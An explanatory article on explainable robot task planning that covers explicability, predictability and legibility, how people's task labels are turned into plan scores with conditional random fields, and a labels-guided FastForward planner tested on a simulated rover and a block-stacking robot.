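# Explainable and predictable robot planning with labelled plans

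## Robot plans and what people expect of them

Explainable robot planning, a field between robotics and artificial intelligence, deals with robots that receive a goal, work out how to reach it, and act among people who have to make sense of what the robots do. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has difficulty moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but a person who does not know about the difficulty will not expect it.

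A robot can work correctly and still not follow the plan a person expects, because the plan that is optimal under the robot's description of itself may not be optimal under the person's. Zhang and colleagues proposed estimating this mismatch through labels. People attach task names such as "collect" or "store" to the robot's actions, which produces a labelled plan. A plan whose actions they can easily name counts as easier to understand.

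### How a robot plans a task

Task planning is choosing which actions to take and in what order. Motion planning computes the path that an arm or a set of wheels follows during an action. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) sets out the usual formalism for task planning, which has five parts: facts, actions, an initial state, a goal, and a cost for each action.

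A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "the lights are on" and "the robot is at the door". Any fact outside the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). Carrying out action a in state s produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

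that is, the old facts minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. A goal lists the facts that must hold at the end and leaves all others open. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. An optimal plan is a valid plan that no other valid plan undercuts.

Researchers commonly write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) published its manual, *PDDL*, for a competition between planning programs. A PDDL description has a domain part, with the actions and the kinds of fact, and a problem part, with one initial state and one goal, so that a single domain serves many problems. One action of the darkening robot might look like this:

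```
(:action press-switch
  :precondition (and (at-switch) (lights-on))
  :effect (and (room-dim) (not (lights-on))))
```

The robot must be at the switch to press it, so a robot that starts at the door needs a two-step plan of going to the switch and then pressing it. An action for breaking the bulb would also add "room-dim", but it would delete "bulb-intact". If the goal is only "room-dim", a state with broken glass on the floor fully satisfies it.

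### The robot model and the expected model

The robot model is the robot's description of its actions, their costs and their effects. The expected model is a person's description of the robot. The two can differ. Suppose a damaged wheel makes any trip across the room cost 10 in the robot model, while the person assumes the robot is undamaged and the trip costs 1. The models agree on everything else.

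| Plan | Cost in the robot model | Cost in the expected model |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the window, close the blinds | 10 + 2 = 12 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Go to the switch, press it | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Break the bulb overhead | 5 | 5 |

The robot breaks the bulb. The person was waiting for it to go to the switch.

A robot that had the right-hand column could notice the conflict and use 6 more units to avoid it, but it usually does not have that column. Zhang and colleagues call the expected model "inherently hidden" because it is in a person's head, is hard to convey, and may not even have the same form as the robot's model. Someone may think of the robot as "tidying up" without thinking about preconditions or costs. The two models can also disagree in many ways. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a taxonomy of this research, includes the state of the world and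 the robot's goals, capabilities and rewards, along with what the observer can see and how well the observer can reason about plans.

The darkening robot lacks an estimate of what the person believes about it. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe such an estimate as a second-order theory of mind, a belief about someone else's belief. Planners that take people into account have long estimated a person's own abilities and intentions, for instance to keep out of the way, but that does not help much here.

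How much of the expected model is hidden varies by setting. Sreedharan and colleagues note that in households and on factory floors, settled norms often dictate how to do a job, and engineers can write the expected model down. In search and rescue, a robot and its human partner may start with the same model, but their models may diverge as the robot's sensors gather more information. Even a perfect copy of the expected model could not replace the robot model, because people may expect plans that the robot cannot carry out, or can carry out only very inefficiently.

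### Legible motion, and why movement is not enough

Two of the field's three main terms, legibility and predictability, come from the study of movement. Roboticists had often described legible motion, which makes the robot's intention clear, as an effect of predictable motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished the two properties in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* and showed in experiments that they can contradict each other.

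In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tie legibility to inferring a goal from an action, and predictability to inferring an action from a goal. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that the colleague is making coffee, while someone who already knows about the coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting, since people make an effort to write legibly for others but use their usual handwriting in a diary.

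Their mathematics makes the conflict concrete. The observer expects the robot to move efficiently, so a trajectory ξ with cost C[ξ] gets the predictability score exp(−C[ξ]), which is highest for the cheapest trajectory. For legibility, the observer has seen only the beginning of the movement and weighs the possible goals G by Bayes' rule:

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | G) · P(G)

When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects standing close together, the direct reach is the most predictable, but for a while it fits both objects about equally well. A reach that bows outward, away from the wrong object, is longer and less expected, but it reveals the target early. In user studies, Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating the motion beyond some threshold confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. They therefore limited their search for legible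 trajectories to those that stay reasonably predictable.

This approach depends on a default expectation. It is reasonable to assume that people expect a moving hand or vehicle to take a short path, so the model of what they expect needs no further study. Task planning has no such default for, say, the order in which a robot should clean a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues add that two different task plans can produce exactly the same motions, and that people may interpret them in very different ways. For example, a robot carrying a box from a bench to a shelf follows the same path whether it is storing the box or clearing the bench for another job. A person who thinks it is storing boxes will wait for the next one, while a person who thinks it is clearing the bench may put a tool down there. A method that scores only the trajectory cannot distinguish the two plans.

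### Explicability, predictability and legibility

The field has three terms for whole plans. The conference version of *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with small gridworlds in which a robot moves from cell to cell and cannot go backwards. Sreedharan and colleagues reuse the drawings and add a score for each term.

Explicability is how closely a plan matches what a person who knows the goal expects. In the drawing, one plan runs straight to the goal and another makes a detour. The robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so the detour may be better in the robot model. An observer who has not thought about the arm sees only a needlessly long route. If D(π, π′) measures the distance between two plans, the explicability of the robot's plan π rises as

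min D(π, π′), taken over all plans π′ that the observer expects,

falls. The distance can compare costs, or simply which actions the plans contain. A plan at distance zero needs no explanation.

People can expect a plan without wanting it. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss a robot that does not vacuum while elderly residents are asleep, which could reflect what the residents want or what they think a sensible robot would do. They suspect that the distinction may make no difference to the algorithm. It would make a difference in the dark room, where a person who has watched the robot break three bulbs will expect it to break a fourth. The plan then becomes explicable, even though the person wants it no more than before.

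Predictability is how easily a person who knows the goal can tell what the robot will do next. The score belongs to the part of the plan that the robot has already carried out, and it is proportional to

1 / (number of ways to complete the plan that the expected model allows).

The drawing for predictability shows several equally short routes to one known goal. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the score after the first step is 1 for the route with only one completion left and 1/2 for the others, which each have two.

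Legibility is how quickly the robot's behaviour reveals which of several goals it is pursuing to an observer who does not know the goal. In the drawing, which has three candidate goals, one plan turns towards its goal with the first action, while another sets off in a direction that leaves all three possible. The simplest score is one divided by the number of goals still possible, so after the first action the first plan scores 1 and the other scores 1/3. On standard planning problems, Persiani and Hellström found that legible plans were generally less efficient, and that problem domains differed in how far legibility could rise.

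The same drawings show that a plan can have one property without another. The two equally short routes that look alike after one step are both optimal in the expected model, so they are fully explicable, but they are unpredictable because the observer cannot tell which one the robot is following until the second step. The detour around the wall is predictable but inexplicable. Because the robot cannot turn back, its first step leaves only one way to the goal, and the observer can foresee every remaining move while still wondering why the robot went that way.

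Before the robot's first step, the observer has only the expected model to go on, so, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, a plan that is predictable from the outset must also be explicable. A plan can be predictable without being explicable only after the robot has started. The observer's judgements can also change during execution, as when a step that looked senseless makes sense two steps later.

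The scores also rest on different assumptions about the observer. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) point out that legibility assumes someone who weighs several possibilities, including the true one, whereas explicability and predictability assume someone with a single model of the robot. Their example is an office robot whose manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. If those are the only options, a path that makes the mail unreachable shows that the robot is delivering coffee. Once the manager notices a bin on the route and allows for errands nobody has mentioned, they can infer very little from the same path.

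Their remedy is to give the observer one more hypothesis, M⁰, which means "I do not know how this robot works" and treats every behaviour as equally likely. Explicability is then proportional to the total probability that the observer still gives to all the other models after watching the robot. On this account, a person who sees the robot smash a bulb shifts belief towards M⁰ and may reasonably suspect a fault. The remedy fits the dark room example better than a distance between plans alone, because it describes how the surprise changes the person's beliefs about the robot.

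### Different uses of the same words

Authors do not agree on these terms, and the overlaps are easy to miss.

| Property | Dragan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chakraborti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour matches what a person expects, given the goal | predictability | explicability | explicability |
| A person who knows the goal can tell what comes next | no separate term | predictability | predictability |
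| Behaviour reveals the goal | legibility | no separate term | legibility |

Predictability, as motion researchers use the term, is close to what task planners call explicability. The two fields' notions of predictability agree when there is exactly one best path, as there often is for a reaching arm, but differ when several plans are equally good.

Zhang and colleagues describe what motion researchers call legibility as analogous to their own predictability, which is how easily a person can guess the robot's next task from the tasks so far. The analogy partly makes sense, since a next task is a kind of small goal and early actions can reveal it. But their observer knows the robot's overall goal from the start, and the observer of legible motion does not.

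They measure explicability by whether people can attach a task label to each action. Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person may be able to label an action without having expected the plan. For example, anyone who sees the robot break the bulb can label the action "darken the room" and still find the plan just as surprising.

Recent papers still define legibility in different ways. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) keeps the motion-planning definitions, in which legibility is the probability of the goal given the motion and predictability is the probability of the motion given the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), legibility is the extent to which an observer correctly interprets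 a message from the robot, which need not involve a choice between goals.

From here on, explicability, predictability and legibility have the meanings that Chakraborti and colleagues give them, except in the scores of Zhang and colleagues. In those scores, explicability means how readily people can label the actions, and predictability means how readily they can guess the next task.

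## Turning people's labels into scores for a plan

Because the expected model is hidden, Zhang and colleagues use labels to estimate how far a plan departs from what a person expects. People label the actions in a set of example plans, and a statistical model learns from these labels to predict the labels for a new plan. A formula then turns the predicted labels into a score.

### From an unknown distance to labels

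In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues, the robot should choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π*)

where cost(π) is the plan's cost in the robot model, π* is the plan that the person expects, and dist measures the difference between the two plans. The weight α determines how much extra cost the robot accepts to stay close to expectations. At α = 0 it simply takes the cheapest plan.

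The robot knows neither π* nor how the person would measure the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that labels can stand in for the whole term:

dist(π, π*) = F(L*(π))

L* is the person's labelling scheme, which assigns a label to every action in the plan, and F turns those labels into a number. The expected plan no longer appears on the right-hand side and matters only because the person's expectations affect the labels. L* is also hidden, but people can provide samples of it by labelling plans, and the robot plans using a model trained on those samples in place of L*.

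Zhang and colleagues justify this by citing psychological research on how people identify actions. They assume that observers naturally interpret behaviour as a series of abstract tasks, so they see a sequence of arm movements as "picking up cup". If an action fits no task, the plan probably doesn't match the observer's idea of the robot.

Sreedharan and colleagues classify the method as "model-free" because nobody has to write down what the person believes about preconditions and costs. Another advantage, which Chakraborti and colleagues mention, is that labels from real people probably reflect the limits of human planning as well, while most methods that do compute an expected plan assume an observer who reasons perfectly.

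Zhang and colleagues define their scores so that 1 is best, but a distance should be lowest for the best plan. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using the share of actions without a label as the distance. For example, observers of the robot that has to darken a room might have no label for breaking the bulb but be able to label both steps of the switch plan. The total is then 5 + α for breaking the bulb and 11 + 0 for using the switch, so the robot uses the switch if α is above 6.

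### The labels and the two scores

Someone has to supply a set of task labels for each domain. An action can receive one of them, several if it contributes to several tasks, or the empty set ∅, which marks it as inexplicable. Three tasks give 2³ = 8 possible labels. In their evaluations, Zhang and colleagues allowed at most one task per label, which leaves four of the eight. They say in the 2017 conference version that this was more convenient for human subjects.

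For explicability, each action needs only a current label, which is the task the action seems to serve. Predictability also requires a next label, which is the task the person expects the robot to take up afterwards. The next label is empty if the person cannot tell what comes next or if no tasks remain. People label each action having seen only the plan up to that point, so the next label is a prediction.

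A plan has N actions, a₁ to a_N, preceded by a dummy action a₀ that marks the start. Explicability θ is the share of actions with a non-empty current label:

θ = (1/N) · Σ 1[cur(aᵢ) ≠ ∅], summed over i = 1, …, N

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Predictability β is the share of actions, now including a₀, at which the person guessed the next task correctly:

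β = (1/(N+1)) · Σ 1[|cur(aᵢ)| = 1 and (next(aᵢ) = cur(aⱼ) or next(aₖ) = ∅ for all k ≥ i)], summed over i = 0, …, N

To count, an action must have exactly one current task, and its next label must match the task that actually follows. The formula takes that task from aⱼ, the first later action with a different current label, or the last action of the plan if there is none. An action also counts if all next labels from that point on are empty, because during the last task there is no next task to predict.

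### The rover example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a rover on a small grid with locations l0 to l8. The rover can drive to a neighbouring location, observe, load a resource and unload it at a storage area. Its goal, which the person knows, is to put something in the storage area at l3 and observe two marked locations. The person has three task labels: COLLECT (C), STORE (S) and OBSERVE (O). The labels do not specify which resource the rover collects, because the person may not care.

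The rover starts at l5, and the person expects it to collect the resource at l4. It does, and because the storage area is nearby, the person expects it to store the resource next. Instead, the rover drives to l1, which the person didn't expect but can still explain as a move towards l0, one of the locations to observe. Then the rover drives back to l4 for no apparent reason, and the person has no label for that move.

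Treated as a whole plan, these steps give N = 4 and the following counts.

| Action | What the rover does | Current label | Next label | Counts towards θ | Counts towards β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | Waits at l5 | START | C | not included | 1 (C follows) |
| a₁ | Drives from l5 to l4 | C | S | 1 | 0 (O follows, not S) |
| a₂ | Loads the resource at l4 | C | S | 1 | 0 (O follows, not S) |
| a₃ | Drives from l4 to l1 | O | S | 1 | 0 (an unlabelled action follows) |
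| a₄ | Drives from l1 to l4 | ∅ | ∅ | 0 | 0 (no current label) |
| Score | | | | 3/4 | 1/5 |

The move to l1 counts fully towards explicability even though it surprised the person. The surprise lowers only the predictability score, because the person guessed a₁ and a₂ wrong.

If the goal were only to fill the storage area, and the rover drove straight from l4 to l3 and unloaded, the labels would be (START, C), (C, S), (C, S), (S, ∅) and (S, ∅), and both scores would be 1. The last two actions count towards β because no task remains.

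Zhang and colleagues call the two measures "correlated by definition". They tested only explicability with people and a physical robot, and expected the conclusions to carry over to predictability. An action without a current label fails the test for both measures, so β can never exceed (Nθ + 1)/(N + 1). But a high θ does not guarantee a high β. For the rover, the limit is 4/5 and the actual β is 1/5.

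The formulas also give every action the same weight, so a plan of twenty actions with one inexplicable action gets θ = 0.95, whether that action is a pointless step to the left or the destruction of a light bulb. Adding more actions that people can label would raise the score further. Zhang and colleagues reply that a planner could not easily add such actions at will, because people label an action in context and would notice that it served no purpose. Another problem is that the empty next label has two meanings. If a person has no idea what the robot will do next during the last few labelled actions, β counts this as a correct guess that nothing more will happen.

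### How a model learns to label

People cannot label every plan a robot considers, so a model has to predict the labels. Zhang and colleagues use a conditional random field (CRF), which labels all the items in a sequence together. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, give the example of "New York", which is a location on its own but part of an organisation's name in "New York Times". A program that labels each word separately will therefore make mistakes. Similarly, a rover's drive from one location to the next can belong to any of the three tasks, depending on what the rover is carrying and what it was doing before.

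The inputs to the model are features of each action, and Zhang and colleagues propose three groups:

- **Plan features** are the name of the action and the facts that hold after it. For the rover's first move, these include "navigate", the rover's new position at l4, and the positions of the resources and the storage area.
- **Action features** describe the motion, such as how smooth it is. A robot crossing a river might seem to be swimming or pedalling, depending on how it moves.
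- **Interaction features** describe the effect on the person, such as how close the robot comes and what the person is doing at the time. Sensors can record these during training, but when the robot is still planning it has to estimate them.

The rover test below used only plan features.

In a CRF, the features x are known and the labels y are hidden. The version that Zhang and colleagues use, a linear-chain CRF, assigns each possible sequence of labels the probability

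p(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) · ∏ₜ exp(Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ))

Each function fₖ checks for one pattern, for example that the current label is S, the previous label was C and the rover is loaded. It typically returns 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not. The weight wₖ determines how much the pattern raises or lowers the probability of the sequence. Z(x) is the sum of the products for all possible label sequences, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

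Suppose the neighbouring labels are fixed and the weights for the rover's move to l1 add up to 2 for OBSERVE, 1 for STORE and 0 for the empty label, with COLLECT ruled out. The exponentials of these totals are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by 11.11 gives OBSERVE a probability of 0.67, STORE 0.24 and the empty label 0.09.

Training finds the weights that make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The trained model then predicts a new plan's labels from its features, and the planner computes θ and β from those labels. With four options per action, a plan of twenty actions has about a trillion possible label sequences. The standard forward-backward algorithm can compute Z(x) without listing them all because each pattern involves only two neighbouring labels.

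Zhang and colleagues considered hidden Markov models as an alternative. A hidden Markov model also describes how the labels generate the features, which requires strong simplifying assumptions, such as that each observation depends only on the current label. A CRF models only the probability of the labels given the features, so it can use many overlapping features. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a joint probability p(x, y), but Sutton and McCallum define a CRF as the conditional probability p(y | x).

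A limitation of the chain structure is that it links each label only to the previous one. The rover's return to l4 is strange because it was at l4 two steps earlier, but neither the features of the return nor the previous label records this directly. The model must rely on indirect clues, such as a previous label of OBSERVE when the rover has not observed anything. Zhang and colleagues concede that a linear chain is very limited in capturing history, but they found it sufficient for their domains. Later work on signalling uses skip-chain models, which add links between distant steps. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest replacing the CRF with recurrent neural networks or transformers.

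Researchers have trained these models on few human labels. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, collected 34 labelled plans for a simulated rescue robot. For each problem, they generated 1,000 copies with the symbols swapped so that the model would not associate labels with particular names.

Asking a language model instead of people might be cheaper still. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether a human observer would find a robot's behaviour explicable. The models did well on plain descriptions, but irrelevant additions to the text led them to make mistakes. These were 2023 versions, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

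### A test with artificial labels

To test how well a CRF can learn a labelling scheme, Zhang and colleagues simulated a rover on a 4 × 4 grid with one to three resources, storage areas and observation points. They also gave the rover hidden goals, which were extra locations it had to visit. To an observer who knew only the public goal, the rover would seem to wander.

A program supplied the labels. After each action, it worked out a plan for the rest of the public goal, and if the remaining plan had not become shorter, it gave the action an empty label. Otherwise, it chose the task mainly by the nearest target. For example, a loaded rover approaching the nearest storage area got the label STORE. If two targets were equally close, the program left the label empty. The next label depended on which target would be nearest once the current task was complete.

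Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 plans with one to three hidden goals and tested it on 100 plans, raising the maximum number of hidden goals from one to six. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, and the number of hidden goals made little difference. They concluded that the approach is effective whether the robot model and the expected model are similar or very different.

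The range is too wide for the individual scores to mean much. A plan with a true explicability of 0.8 could receive anything from 0.4 to the maximum of 1. If two plans had true scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the model could predict 0.5 and 0.85 and still be within the range, so the robot would pick the worse plan. If all the true scores were between 0.6 and 1, a program that always predicted 0.8 would also be within the range, at between 80% and 133% of the true score.

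Two results suggest that the model did better than a program with one fixed answer. More hidden goals make the rover's behaviour less explicable, so such a program would overestimate the scores more and more as goals were added. The model's accuracy held up even with twice as many hidden goals as in its training plans. In a separate test with several hidden goals, the plans that the model ranked highest had better true scores than plans picked at random. The model therefore seems more useful for comparing plans than for judging a single one.

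A good score also does not mean that the labels are right. Explicability would be the same if the model labelled every STORE action COLLECT, because θ depends only on whether a label is empty. And since a program produced the labels, the test had no labellers who changed their minds or disagreed with each other. The test shows that a CRF can roughly learn a consistent rule from 1,000 examples, but it does not show that people follow a consistent rule when they label plans.

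### Objections to labels as a measure of understanding

The rover's move to l1 supports the objection of Chakraborti and colleagues that people can label an action without having expected it. The consequences are worse in the dark room. If observers label breaking the bulb "darken the room", the bulb plan has an explicability of 1 and no penalty, so the robot will break the bulb however large α is.

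Predictability can sometimes make up for this, as it did for the rover. It does not help with the bulb, because an observer who expects the robot to darken the room next is right. Both scores are therefore perfect, even though the observer is shocked by what the robot does. Narrower labels such as "use the switch" and "close the blinds" would expose the problem, so the result depends heavily on who draws up the list of tasks.

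Later studies used more direct questions. Zakershahrak and Zhang kept the formula for θ but asked people after each robot action whether it made sense. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, had people mark each action as explicable or not. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 participants rated their surprise at a household robot's behaviour from 1 to 5. A surprise rating comes closer to measuring expectation than a task name does.

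There is some evidence that labels reflect what people think of a plan as a whole. In an experiment with a robot that stacked blocks, Zhang and colleagues asked 13 people to label the actions and then rate from 1 to 10 how comprehensible each plan was. They measured agreement between label scores and ratings with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 if two measures agree perfectly. It was 0.78 for plans from their own planner and 0.67 for cost-optimal plans. If the two measures have equal variance, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.64 and 0.50.

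That is moderate agreement, and it was weaker for the optimal plans, which people found harder to understand. The same people gave the labels and the ratings one after the other, so some of the agreement may reflect a wish to be consistent. The only label was "building tower", so labelling was a yes-or-no question. Participants also rated how comprehensible the plans were, so it is unclear whether they had expected them.

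Kulkarni and colleagues provide better evidence on expectation, because they had an explicit model of what people expected and could compute the distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan, which Zhang and colleagues have to guess. They measured this distance in three ways, comparing the plans' actions, the causal links between those actions, and the states the plans passed through. They then used the three distances to predict the share of actions that people had marked as explicable. A random forest, a flexible statistical model, accounted for 90% of the variation in that share for a simulated car and 75% for a delivery robot.

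This supports the assumption that labels can be used in place of distance, at least when they are simple yes-or-no ones. However, the car had only 159 labelled samples and the delivery robot only 40. Ridge regression, a simpler linear method, also reached just 54% and 31%.

#### Preferences instead of expectations

Labellers may also report what they would like the robot to do instead of what they expect. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the experiments of both Zhang and Kulkarni as "noticeably susceptible" to this. For example, Kulkarni and colleagues used a questionnaire to build their expected model of the car, and all 20 participants agreed that the car "should automatically turn signal lights on before lane change". They may have meant that they expect cars to do this, or that they want them to.

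If people label plans by preference, the score no longer shows whether a plan will surprise people. A shorter workshop paper by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*, argues that robots should not learn expected behaviour from human demonstrations, because people may expect a robot to act differently from how they would. Labelling the robot's own plans avoids that problem, but labellers can still confuse what they expect with what they want.

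The next label is less vulnerable, because it is a prediction that can be checked against what the robot does. Someone who writes STORE because they want the rover to store the resource will often be wrong. Unfortunately, the experiment with people left out predictability.

#### One model for many people

People have different expectations, and Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model trained on feedback from a crowd is much use to a particular person working with a robot. The car questionnaire supports their doubt. Participants split 9 to 11 on whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane, and just as evenly on how it should respond to a parked emergency vehicle. Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of the expected model and settled the other six by majority vote. Even on those six, the 20 participants gave 19 minority answers,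 an average of almost one each.

One possible remedy is to learn a separate labelling model for each type of person. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), which trained its labelling model on earlier users with similar knowledge, suggested this. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati developed the idea in *Not all users are the same* (2021) for a rescue robot with five types of supervisor. One type believes the robot doesn't need to refuel and may break down in a puddle, while another is puzzled when the robot picks up a first-aid kit.

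The program has to find the types itself. For each labeller, it first estimates the smallest set of facts about the robot that would make all its behaviour explicable to them, and it groups labellers who need similar facts. It then counts the disagreements within each group, where two members had the same information but labelled the same step differently. A single group has many disagreements, and splitting it reduces them. Soni and colleagues stop when further splitting makes little difference, and train one labelling model per group. When a new person arrives, the robot starts with a guess about their type and revises it as they label its actions.

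This takes more data than pooling. The data must identify who gave each label, and different people must have labelled the same steps, or there are no disagreements to count. The method also assumes that people fall into a limited number of types, so an operator with unusual expectations would still get a model trained on other people's labels.

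## Finding plans that people expect and can predict

Once a model has learned how people label plans, a robot can generate several complete plans and carry out the one with the best scores, or it can compute the scores during planning and use them to guide the search. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in simulation, and the second also with people and a physical robot. Other researchers use a planning model instead of task labels to infer what an observer expects, which requires stronger assumptions about the observer.

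### Choosing among finished plans

The robot chooses from a set of candidate plans, for example all plans whose cost is within a certain percentage of the lowest, and this requires no changes to the planner. The trained model labels the actions of each candidate, and the formulas for explicability (θ) and predictability (β) turn the labels into scores. The robot then picks a plan with good scores.

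The result depends on which plans are in the candidate set. In the dark room, breaking the bulb has a cost of 5 in the robot model and using the switch has a cost of 11. If the limit is 50% above the lowest cost, the bulb plan is the only candidate, so the labels don't affect the choice. The limit must be at least 120% above the lowest cost to include the switch plan. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, generating candidates that differ from each other as much as possible.

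One test of plan selection used the simulated rover with hidden goals. For each of 50 public goals, the model's choice from 20 candidate plans was compared with a random choice, using labels from the program that stood in for a person. With at most one hidden goal, the two choices were about equally good. As the number of hidden goals rose, the model's choices became clearly more explicable than the random ones. Their advantage in predictability was less consistent, and was statistically significant at only three of the six hidden-goal levels.

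A random choice is easy to beat, however, and no planner would choose a plan at random. The 20 candidate plans also served different hidden goals, so a rover that had to visit a particular location could not have switched to a plan that skipped it.

### Letting the labels guide the search

Selection wastes effort on plans that the robot then rejects. The second method builds the scores into FastForward (FF), a well-known planner by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel. The modified planner works as follows:

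1. Take a state from the list of open states, which at first contains only the initial state. If the state satisfies the goal, return the plan that led to it.
2. Find every state that the robot can reach from there with one more action.
3. For each of these new states, sketch the rest of the plan.
4. Join the actions so far to the sketch, and let the trained model label the whole sequence.
5. Compute θ and β from the labels and combine them with the estimated remaining cost into one number h, where lower is better.
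6. If the best new state has a lower h than any state before it, drop all other open states and continue from there. Otherwise, add all the new states to the list.

The sketch in step 3 is a relaxed plan, which ignores the delete effects of actions. When the rover drives from l4 to l1 in a relaxed plan, it counts as being in both places, so it never has to drive back. The sketch is quick to compute as a result, but may not be a valid plan. The facts that would hold after each sketched action are therefore unreliable, so the labelling model receives only the actions' names.

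This matters for the rover because its observers find driving back and forth strange. A sketch never needs a return trip, so the planner cannot predict one and can penalize it only when the search reaches that step.

Zhang and colleagues do not fix how to combine the scores and the cost in step 5. They note that the right weights depend on the setting, and that predictability may matter little where people and robots do not work closely together. Zakershahrak and Zhang, who adapted the method for a rescue team, give a formula for explicability:

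h = (1 − θ) · N · r + r

N is the number of actions in the whole sequence, including the sketch, and r is the number in the sketch. Since (1 − θ) · N equals u, the number of actions without a label, the formula reduces to h = r · (1 + u).

Suppose the rover has loaded its resource and can drive either to the storage area or to l1. The sketch from the storage area has 5 more actions, and the model can label every action. The sketch from l1 has only 4, but one action in the sequence has no label. A planner that considers only the number of remaining actions continues from l1. The formula gives 5 · 1 = 5 for the storage area and 4 · 2 = 8 for l1, so the rover goes to the storage area.

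The formula penalises the same strange action less as the plan gets closer to the goal. An action without a label adds 10 to h when ten actions remain and 1 when one action remains. At the goal, r is 0, so there is no penalty.

Step 6, known as enforced hill climbing, makes the search fast because the planner keeps each improvement and discards the alternatives, but it may miss the plan with the best balance of cost and explicability. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues resets the best value of h at every step, which would make the planner accept the best new state even if it was worse than the last one. The conference version corrects this.

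#### What the search gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues compared the modified planner with ordinary FF on rover problems with up to six hidden locations. They ran several trials of 100 problems each, but kept only the problems in which ordinary FF's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85. When the modified planner used only θ, explicability rose significantly in every trial, and predictability rose by less. When it used only β, both scores rose significantly, as expected from the overlap between the two formulas.

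The plans also became longer. All rover actions cost the same, so a plan's cost is its number of steps. The figures come from the runs that used β.

| Trial | Ordinary FF (average steps) | Modified FF (average steps) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |
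| Average | 23.1 | 24.6 | 6.5% |

Zhang and colleagues put the extra cost at "about 10%" in both the preprint and the conference version. Their own figures average only 6.5%, and just two of the six trials come close to 10%. However, because of the cut-off at 0.85, the gains apply to problems on which an ordinary planner does badly. A robot whose lowest-cost plans already make sense to people would gain less.

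### A robot that stacks blocks

The test with people used a robot that built towers from blocks on a table. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift. The robot could tell heavy blocks from light ones by their markers, but they looked the same to people. In one problem, the robot had to build a tower of three blocks, with a heavy block already on the left side of the table. The plan that took the least effort was to leave it there and put two light blocks on top. With the modified planner, the robot moved the heavy block instead, which took more effort but made more sense to people who did not know about the weights.

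Zhang and colleagues trained the labelling model on 23 problems with towers of three blocks, for which they had written and labelled the plans by hand. They turned these into about 15,000 training samples by swapping the block names. They then chose eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks and filmed the robot carrying out two plans for each, one from the modified planner and one from a planner that minimised cost. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched the videos, labelled the actions and rated each plan from 1 to 10.

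| | Modified planner | Cost-optimal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could label | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Average explicability of a plan | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Average rating for comprehensibility | 9.65 | 6.92 |

The differences in explicability and ratings were both significant (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that a planner can learn to avoid plans that puzzle people. The model could also handle towers of four and five blocks, which were somewhat different from its training examples.

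It is weaker evidence for task labels, because "building tower" was the only label and the model never had to distinguish one task from another. The training set also held less information than its size suggests, because renaming blocks adds no new behaviour. The lowest-cost plan differed from the most explicable one in only 4 of the 23 problems. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked test problems in which the lowest-cost plan was likely to look strange, so little can be inferred about towers in general from the gap of almost 20 percentage points.

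The experiment also did not include a simpler planner that assigned every block the same weight. People could not see which blocks were heavy, so they probably expected the robot to treat all blocks alike, and this planner might have produced much the same plans without labels. Learning from labels is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the observers have overlooked.

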